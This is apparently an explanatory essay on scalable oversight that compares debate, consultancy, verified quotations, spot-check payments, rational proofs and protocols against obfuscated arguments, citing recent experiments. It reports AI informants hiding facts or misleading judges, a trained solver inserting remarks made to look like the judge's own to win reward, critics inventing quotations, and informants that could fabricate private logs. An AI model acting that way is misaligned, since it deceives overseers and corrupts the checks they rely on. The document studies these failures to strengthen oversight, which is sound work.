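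In assigned debate and assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses which answer each debater or consultant defends. An assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is correct only half the time, which makes assigned consultancy easy to beat.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Fabien Roger, whose 2024 version also trains the system on how likely the judge thinks its chosen answer is to be right. A judge who always believes an open consultant is as accurate as the consultant, which can be hard to improve on. In the paper's test, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. This helped them when GPT-4 was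 wrong, but gave them no advantage overall.

### Quotations the judge can trust

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The interface highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program to check each quotation against the story and mark it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

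When an informant says "the test log shows a memory error," the judge has to take the informant's word for it. Once the informant quotes the line and a program confirms that it is in the log, the judge only has to work out what the line means, but still has to do so without seeing the next one.

The program also needs a reliable copy of the source. In these experiments, the researchers had the stories. For a private test on a customer's machine, the customer could keep the log and run the comparison. If the informant has the only copy, it can invent a log, and its quotes from that log will pass the comparison.

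If the overseer has the whole log but its judge model hasn't read it, a debater that finds the important line has only done a search the overseer could have done itself.

### Why opponents disclose what one informant would withhold

In a 1986 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, a decision-maker relies on interested parties who can withhold facts but can't make them up. Through the unravelling described earlier, a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can learn everything from a single party, provided it knows what that party wants and which facts it could have disclosed. When informed parties have opposed interests, even a decision-maker who takes every disclosure at face value can reach the decision it would make with all the facts.

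In the earlier example, a crash at another customer raises the forecast from 10% to 40%, and that customer's old hardware then lowers it to 20%. A consultant arguing for "crash" mentions only the first fact and leaves the overseer at 40%, while one arguing for "no crash" says nothing and leaves it at 10%. In a debate, the debater for "crash" reveals the first fact, and its opponent then gains 0.415 bits by revealing the second. The overseer ends at 20%, as it would if it knew everything.

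The argument has several assumptions that an overseer should check:

- Both debaters know the relevant facts. If only one of them ran the private test, the other can't reveal a bad result.
- The judge can verify what they disclose and draws the right conclusion from it. Theorists have also studied arguments too tangled for a judge to check.
- There is room for every important fact, and disclosing one costs nothing.
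- Whenever the judge is wrong, one side gains by correcting it. Neither debater has a reason to mention that both answers are wrong, and two copies of one model may have the same reason to hide a flaw.

The argument also takes the facts as given. Rewarding debaters for winning gives them a reason to look for facts that favour their side, but they may not look very hard if a good speech would be as likely to win.

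An overseer with only one informant can at least choose what to inspect. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes reviews in which a claim gains credit only by passing checks, however persuasive the informant is. In one example, a conference organiser tests the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by picking one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checking it. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J, and the informant can't steer the organiser away from the conflict.

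### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, as the disclosure argument predicts. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, one reason was that the honest debater had missed useful evidence.

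Debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did, 3.5% against 5.8% on average, but judges learned more from debates. Michael and colleagues measured learning by the change in the log of the judge's probability for the correct answer, which rose by 0.09 bits per round in debates and by only 0.01 in consultancies. A judge who is right 74% of the time can gain almost nothing on this measure, because a few confident mistakes cancel many correct answers.

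When GPT-4 took the roles of debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and in debates 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Khan and colleagues made models' arguments more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each and having another model pick the most persuasive. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

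### Splitting the gain between access and argument

These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the story's contents and how much from the arguing. An overseer can estimate this by measuring a judge's accuracy in four conditions:

- A: the judge alone, without the source
- S: the judge with the source
- H: the judge after a debate about a source it can't see
- V: the judge after a debate about a source it can see

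The gain from a debate about a hidden source is then

H − A = [(H − A) − (V − S)] + (V − S).

V − S is what argument adds for a judge who already has the source, including help finding a passage the judge missed. The bracketed term is the rest of the gain, which comes from access to the source. If A, S, H and V are 50%, 80%, 75% and 85%, the debate gains 25 points, 5 from argument and 20 from access.

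The split assumes that arguing helps as much when the source is hidden as when it is visible. It may help more when the source is hidden, because the judge has more to gain from a good explanation, or less, because the judge is less able to spot a bad one. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so the questions should be hard enough that S is well below that.

Even without V, the hidden-story results set a limit. V can't exceed 100%, so arguing can account for at most 100% − S. The last two columns of the table apply this limit to the published accuracies, though neither paper splits its gain this way.

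| Judges | Alone (A) | Consultancy, story hidden | Debate, story hidden (H) | With the story (S) | Gain from debate | Least part due to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% | 34 points | 26.5 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 28 points | 20 points |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% | 28 points | 17 points |

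The 50% reflects the judges' initial probabilities, which were nearly always close to even. The 92.5% in the first row is estimated from the debaters' opinions of the questions, and the 89% comes from other people's answers to similar questions. Khan and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher, which would increase the share of the gain due to access. So at least 60% of the gain in every row came from facts in the story. These experiments are good evidence that debate can get facts from informants who have them, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge reason.

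### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with language models in every role. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, nothing was hidden. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat a judge answering alone without the article, but not a judge that had it. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

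In tests of open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to repeat its own mistakes. In open debate, where one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy and accepted right ones slightly less often.

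In 2026 newer models produced larger gains from debate on visible evidence, though not for every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, chose whether to agree, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

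The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though for one of the three the gain shrank to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no clear change. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judges in the three improved pairs accepted 7 to 10 points less often. These judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

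Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairs of critic and judge from the others. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. When there was a critic, the successful judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarised the critic's claims. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the same two failed both conditions.

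Later speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw anything after the critic's first message.

In June 2026, the same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They reported that debate improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. Their scores can also be used to compare debate with a judge that sees only the problem and the proposed solution. This comparison is V − S, the visible side of the four-way split, measured in macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

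| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only (S) | Consultancy | Debate (V) | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.8 | +15.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
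| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

In mathematics, much of debate's lead over consultancy comes from consultants making the judge worse. For the gpt-oss pair, the whole lead disappears when debate is compared with a judge that sees only the solution. To measure what a debate adds, an overseer should therefore compare it with a judge that has the same material but no advocate.

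A commenter on the June results objected that macro-F1 favours balanced verdicts, even from a judge that guesses. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses "correct" half the time scores 50, and one that guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores 40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explains about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge's accuracy also rose by 7.6 points for that pair, and by about 11 for each of the two logic pairs.

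Since nothing was hidden, all of these gains come from derivations. The critic notices that a program fails on a certain input, or that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the puzzle's examples, and the judge can confirm it. In the Gemini pair, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. But the judges may have confirmed less than their written reasoning suggests. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just following the critic.

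### Letting informants concede

Fixed sides can also waste what the informants know. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. On difficult science and general-knowledge questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides.

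The analysis covers questions on which the two models start with different answers and at least one is right, so 49.2% is about what a coin toss between the two answers would give. When the models end up agreeing, the judge usually accepts their answer, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, but an informant that earns more when the judge prefers its own answer has no reason to concede.

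### Beliefs recorded before the debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answer and confidence before and after the debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. The researchers chose the judges so that about half held a mistaken belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, and had no access to a hidden source.

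After a debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate judges started below 50%, so even random answers afterwards would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, which gives the final gap of nine points a standard error of about eight. The study therefore gives some evidence that debate leaves judges more accurate than consultancy does, but better evidence that debate changes mistaken beliefs.

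When groups of human judges voted, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added no significant improvement.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which might be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave judges true or false beliefs through their instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly worse. Panels of three or seven AI judges didn't reliably do better by voting.

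The debaters drew on knowledge from training, much of which was probably published, so an overseer with a search engine and enough time could find most of what these judges learned for itself. Recording the judges' beliefs beforehand mattered because several of the AI judges already knew over 85% of the answers.

### Training models to win debates

Most of these experiments used models without further training, but debate is meant to supply a training reward. An early example of such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained open-source models to debate about stories that the judge couldn't see.

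Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with everything visible. One copy of the model solves a problem, and another writes a critique arguing that it is wrong. A weaker judge, which doesn't change during training, votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

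Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The steady accuracy is probably more important than the higher peak, since an overseer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

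The critic learned to win, sometimes by finding real gaps in a solution and sometimes by complaining about the wording of the problem. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because the reward outweighed the instruction. Without a word limit, critics wrote long critiques that won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

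When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. A program that checked quotations could have caught these. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable.

The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated such training in 2026 without changing any model. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated choosing the solutions the judge liked best. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. In the simulation, choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones added no significant benefit, possibly because the solver was under too little pressure for a better critic to matter.

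### Why winning does not measure novelty

In the training by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's and critic's rewards always sum to 1, whether the judge has learned something new, learned nothing or come to believe something false. Rewarding them for winning makes them compete for the judge's verdict, and the reward doesn't depend on where the winning argument came from.

Suppose the overseer hasn't read its logs and initially puts the chance of a crash at 50%, while both debaters know what the logs say and that the private test went badly. Under the rule used by Michael and colleagues, the debater for "crash" gains 0.485 bits by summarising the logs and another 0.363 by quoting the test result. It would gain the same amounts if the logs were secret and the test result were in the overseer's files.

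Subtracting the log of the judge's recorded opening probability, p₀, makes the reward log₂(p/p₀). This stops informants from gaining reward by choosing to defend what the judge already believes. But once the question and sides are fixed, p₀ is constant, so the correction doesn't change how much each speech raises or lowers the reward. Training methods that compare several attempts at the same debate cancel the constant.

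To stop rewarding the log summary, the overseer has to show its own analysis to the judge before the debate, so that the judge starts at 70%. The summary then gains nothing, while the test result still gains 0.363 bits.

That still leaves a reward for persuasion, because a debater earns just as much for moving the judge towards a wrong answer. Where the correct answer is known, the overseer can instead measure

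log₂( judge's final probability of the correct answer / its recorded opening probability ),

as Michael and colleagues did. To find out how much of this came from the debate, it should also run the judge without a debate for the same amount of time, as with any change of mind.

This score is harder to use as a reward. A debater assigned to the wrong side would be penalized for arguing well, so the debaters would have to choose their own sides. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar when they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions well itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. For now, the score is probably more useful for deciding which informants and sources to pay for than for training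 the debaters.

The score also needs a well-calibrated judge. Carro and colleagues found that when human judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right only 75% of the time. If the evidence supports 75%, a judge who moves from 50% to 95% loses 0.14 bits on average, while one who moves to 75% gains 0.19, even though both choose the same answer.

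## Paying separately for derivations

When nothing is hidden from the judge, debate can produce only derivations. An overseer may still want to buy those, and it can price them differently from private facts because it could do the work itself.

### The price ceiling

An overseer should pay no more for a derivation than the answer is worth to it or than redoing the work would cost, whichever is lower. Suppose a bit is worth $1,000 to the overseer, so the log analysis, at 0.119 bits, is worth $119. If an engineer could do the analysis for $50, the overseer would have ordered it anyway, and the informant saves it $50. If the engineer would charge $600, the overseer would have gone without the analysis, so the informant's work is worth the full $119. The overseer should also subtract the cost of any checking, so a $20 check lowers the maximum payment to $30 in the first case and $99 in the second.

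The actual price should usually be far lower, because competition between AI systems will push it towards the few cents the analysis costs them. In training, a reward close to the ceiling would also draw effort away from private tests.

How the overseer should pay depends on how hard the answer is to find and how hard it is to check.

| Derivation | Cost of finding | Cost of checking | How to pay |
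|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes in one log | Low | Low | The overseer does it itself |
| Factors of a large number | High | One multiplication | Pay if the check passes |
| Proof in a formal language | High and hard to predict | Some computing time, plus a careful look at the statement | Pay if the check passes |
| Analysis of a million logs | High | About as high | Recheck a random share |
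| Long argument with a hidden flaw | Low | Possibly too high for anyone | Use debate rules that penalise fragile arguments |

### Two answers from 2026 that were easy to check

RSA encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. RSA-896 is an 896-bit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two 135-digit factors, which Weis found on September 19, 2026 with Anthropic's AI system Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs. If each costs $2 an hour to rent, redoing the work would cost about $530,000. A laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

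Few overseers should pay close to $530,000 for these factors, because the factors don't unlock anything. The same work on a key that a bank relied on could be worth far more. RSA Laboratories once offered prizes of $10,000 to $200,000 for factoring numbers of 576 to 2,048 bits. It didn't have to trust the winners, because it could check their factors by multiplying them.

The cost of redoing a derivation can also fall quickly. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) counts two factoring records in 16 days. An overseer that bases its price on this cost has to keep its cost estimate up to date.

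The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, follows from axioms that every mathematician had, yet nobody proved it for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

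The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

1. The statement in Lean says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The files compile without errors.
3. The theorem they prove is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Only the first requires human judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. An overseer that pays for machine-checked derivations should likewise write the statement itself and keep the checker out of the informant's reach.

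Passing these checks shows that a proof is correct but doesn't explain it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's readable account ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines. The hypothesis was already publicly known to be true, so the new version didn't add to the answer, though it may make the proof easier to study. An overseer that wants an explanation should ask for one and pay for it separately.

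When answers are this easy to check, the overseer can pay only for those that pass and doesn't need to fine the rest. But the payment has to cover failed attempts. If an attempt costs the informant $8 and succeeds one time in four, the payment has to be at least $32.

### Rechecking a random share

For an analysis of a million logs, the only reliable check may be to redo it. The overseer can do this for a random share of reports and fine informants whose reports are wrong. Let w be the payment, c the cost of doing the work honestly, F the fine and q the probability of a recheck. An honest informant keeps w − c. One that makes up an answer at no cost expects

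(1 − q)w − qF = w − q(w + F).

Honesty therefore pays when

q(w + F) ≥ c.

With w = 10, c = 8 and F = 30, q has to be at least 8/40, so the overseer rechecks one report in five. If redoing the work costs 100, the overseer spends an average of 30 per report, 10 on the payment and 20 on rechecks, compared with 100 for doing all the work itself.

Some informants have no money to pay a fine. With F = 0 and the same payment, the overseer would have to recheck 80% of reports and would spend 90. Raising the payment to about 28 gives the informant more to lose, so the overseer can recheck only 28% of reports and spend about 57 in total.

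The condition assumes that a made-up answer is always wrong. If a guess is right with probability g, the condition becomes

q(1 − g)(w + F) ≥ c.

For a yes-or-no answer that a coin toss gets right half the time, the overseer has to recheck 40% of reports. If a signal that takes little effort to obtain is right 70% of the time, the overseer has to recheck 67%. The overseer should therefore ask for details that are hard to guess, such as how many crashes the logs contain and when they happened.

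Rechecks can also wrongly fail honest reports. If a fifth of them do, the overseer has to recheck 25% of reports, and an honest informant only just breaks even. Larger fines allow fewer rechecks but make this problem worse. With a fine of 790, rechecking one report in a hundred is enough, but an honest informant loses 800 for each mistaken recheck. In training, a penalty that rare may also teach the model very little.

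*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes that randomly chosen challengers do the rechecking, each for a small reward. If a challenger reports a mistake, the challenger and the informant play a verification game, and the loser pays the winner a large penalty. Challengers who never find a mistake may stop looking, so an overseer using this design would want to plant some false reports.

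### Paying for a computation with a scoring rule

For some computations, a scoring rule can replace the full recheck. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced such schemes in 2012 and called them rational proofs. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) explains that the payment is designed so that an informant that maximises it also gives the correct answer.

Suppose the overseer wants to know what share of a million logs record a memory error. The informant reports a share r. The overseer opens one log at random, sets y to 1 if it records an error and 0 if it doesn't, and pays a fixed fee minus

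S · (r − y)²,

where S sets the stakes. If the true share is p, this charge averages S · [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²], which is lowest when r = p. The informant does best to report the exact share, although the overseer opens only one log.

However, small mistakes cost the informant very little. If the true share is 4%, reporting 5% adds only 0.0001 · S to the average charge. To make an $8 count worthwhile for an informant that would otherwise guess 5%, S has to be $80,000. An honest informant is then charged $128 if the log records no error and $73,728 if it does, which happens one time in 25. A fee of $3,080 covers the average charge and the cost of counting, so the overseer pays a net $8 on average, but few informants could bear the risk. Averaging the charge over 400 logs would make it about twenty times less variable, but with 400 logs the overseer could estimate the share to within about a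 percentage point without the informant.

*Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) measures this weakness by the difference in expected reward between the informant's best and second-best messages. For an exact count of a million logs, the second-best report is off by one, and the difference is a trillionth of S. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) extends scoring rules to several informants and much harder problems, but the theory works best for informants that respond to even tiny differences in pay.

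### A market in unproved statements

Forecast scores can also set the payment for a derivation if someone will finish the computation later. For example, if the log analysis will be ready the day after the release, the overseer can pay today for a forecast of its result.

Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory of logical induction on a market of this kind. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a reasonable price is 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a trader who works this out first can buy at 10 cents and make a 90-cent profit. One who does the same calculation after the price reaches $1 earns nothing, so the market rewards faster reasoning.

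A logical inductor is a reasoner whose probabilities are the prices in such a market, set so that no trader with a realistic amount of computing time can exploit them, that is, have potential gains that grow without limit while potential losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm that simulates the traders, limits their budgets and chooses each day's prices to prevent such gains. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, their prices will approach $1 in time, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

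The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. But an overseer can still use the idea of paying for probabilities that a later computation will settle. It might ask an informant for the probability that each of a thousand derivations is correct, recompute fifty chosen at random, and pay according to the log score on those fifty. Unlike a flat fine for errors, this lets the informant express doubt and penalizes confident mistakes most.

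### Letting an opponent find the mistake

Checking part of a derivation saves little if a single false step can invalidate the whole. Suppose each derivation has 100 steps, one of which is false, and each step takes one unit of work to redo. Checking one random step takes one unit and finds the mistake 1% of the time. Redoing one derivation in every hundred in full takes the same work on average and catches just as many mistakes. But if an opponent can point to the false step, the overseer only needs to check that step.

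Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this cross-examination. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most about

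log₂ s + 3

bits, or 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can decide a problem efficiently exactly when the number of bits the judge reads grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These results are encouraging for an overseer with little time, but bits are a poor measure of human effort, since a single step in a legal argument might take an hour to understand.

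Alice also has to write out the whole computation. The first theory of debate, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, an honest debater can manage with a realistic amount, but the protocol covers fewer problems. It works when there is a complete step-by-step procedure to write out, whereas the original idea was to keep splitting a hard question into easier ones.

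### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Splitting a question into parts can hide a mistake from both debaters. Suppose Alice claims in August 2026 that RSA-896 is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows one of Alice's claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one. If the judge can't follow Bob's test and asks him to name the false claim, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

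Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It arose unintentionally in experiments. It means that an overseer that pays for derivations can be given a false argument that is easy to write and nearly impossible to refute.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a tiny probability of containing a factor, with the probabilities adding up to one. Alice can't reliably tell which estimate to attack without factoring the number herself.

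The drawback of this protection is that Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. If her number really were prime, an argument that depended on a million separate ranges would not be stable. An honest estimator can defeat false arguments even without this condition, but an informant with a correct but unstable derivation might earn nothing.

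*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false claim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

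If each paper's support depends on a similar vote, and so on for d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/4^d. With three levels this is one in 64, so about 290 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing Alice, even though the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this rate of growth without assumptions about how people make judgements. Under their rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

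Fines could reduce the number of debates further, although Li and colleagues don't analyse payments. With the payment, cost and fine from the spot-check example, a 20% chance of exposing a false report is enough to make honesty more profitable than lying. Reaching that chance takes one debate for a single-level argument and 15 for a three-level argument.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

These theorems treat human judgement as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead allow the reviewer to make mistakes in their interactive-proof model of people reviewing a language model's claims. The reviewer accepts a claim after enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails.

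Suppose each check would miss a false claim at most half the time, and the reviewer carries out 2% of checks wrongly. With five checks, the reviewer accepts a false claim at most 3.8% of the time and accepts a true claim from an honest, competent informant at least 90% of the time. With ten checks, these figures fall to about 0.1% and 82%. The extra checks catch more false claims, but the overseer may then fine almost a fifth of its honest informants.

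Smaller checks should be easier, but the evidence that people can combine them reliably is weak. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model reviewed answers. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

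### Private facts as premises

All these methods assume that the judge can check whatever the derivation starts from. In the cross-examination protocol, the judge can read any bit of the input, and the debaters have to see it too. Li and colleagues give the debaters and the judge access to the same human judgements. Zhang and colleagues let the informant hold private documents, but these count as evidence only through checks the reviewer can carry out. A rational proof of the kind described above requires the overseer to open a random log itself.

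Suppose an informant reports that its private test on the customer's machine ended in a memory error, and argues that such an error implies a 90% chance of a crash. An opponent without access to the machine can challenge the argument but not the test result, so the overseer could pay for a correct derivation from a made-up result.

Lean is a useful model for separating private facts from derivations. A proof in Lean may rely on unproved assumptions, but a command lists all of them. Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof found only Lean's three standard axioms. An overseer can similarly require each report to list its private facts as premises. It can then pay for the derivation as a conditional claim, such as "if the test ended in this error, the chance of a crash is 90%". An opponent or a recheck can test that claim against the public inputs. To pay for the premise, the overseer still needs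 a known outcome or a second informant with access to the machine.

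## Testing whether a scheme paid for information

An overseer that prices facts and derivations separately still has to check which it received. Better answers aren't a reliable sign, because informants can often do well without the source they are supposed to consult. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading AI models questions about medical scans and other images without supplying the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, and it beat radiologists on new questions by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, so reading an informant's reasoning isn't a reliable check either.

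A rising score can hide a decline in a particular skill. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a small model on geometry problems with diagrams. Its score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on a test of finding a named point in a plot and reading the point's coordinates fell from 45.5% to 41%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an AI system can become more accurate by making better use of evidence its user already has, which does little to improve the user's decisions.

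### A game with a hidden hazard

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, which records separately whether agents obtain a fact, pass it on and use it. Two agents each have a case with several options and see the utility of each option. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The right choice is the safe option with the highest utility. In one example, the utilities are 13 for A, 8 for C, 6 for B and 2 for D. A is unsafe, so the right choice is C.

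1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case for a local reward, or gives up that reward and pays to learn the other agent's hazard.
2. An agent that paid can post a warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent reads the board and chooses an option.

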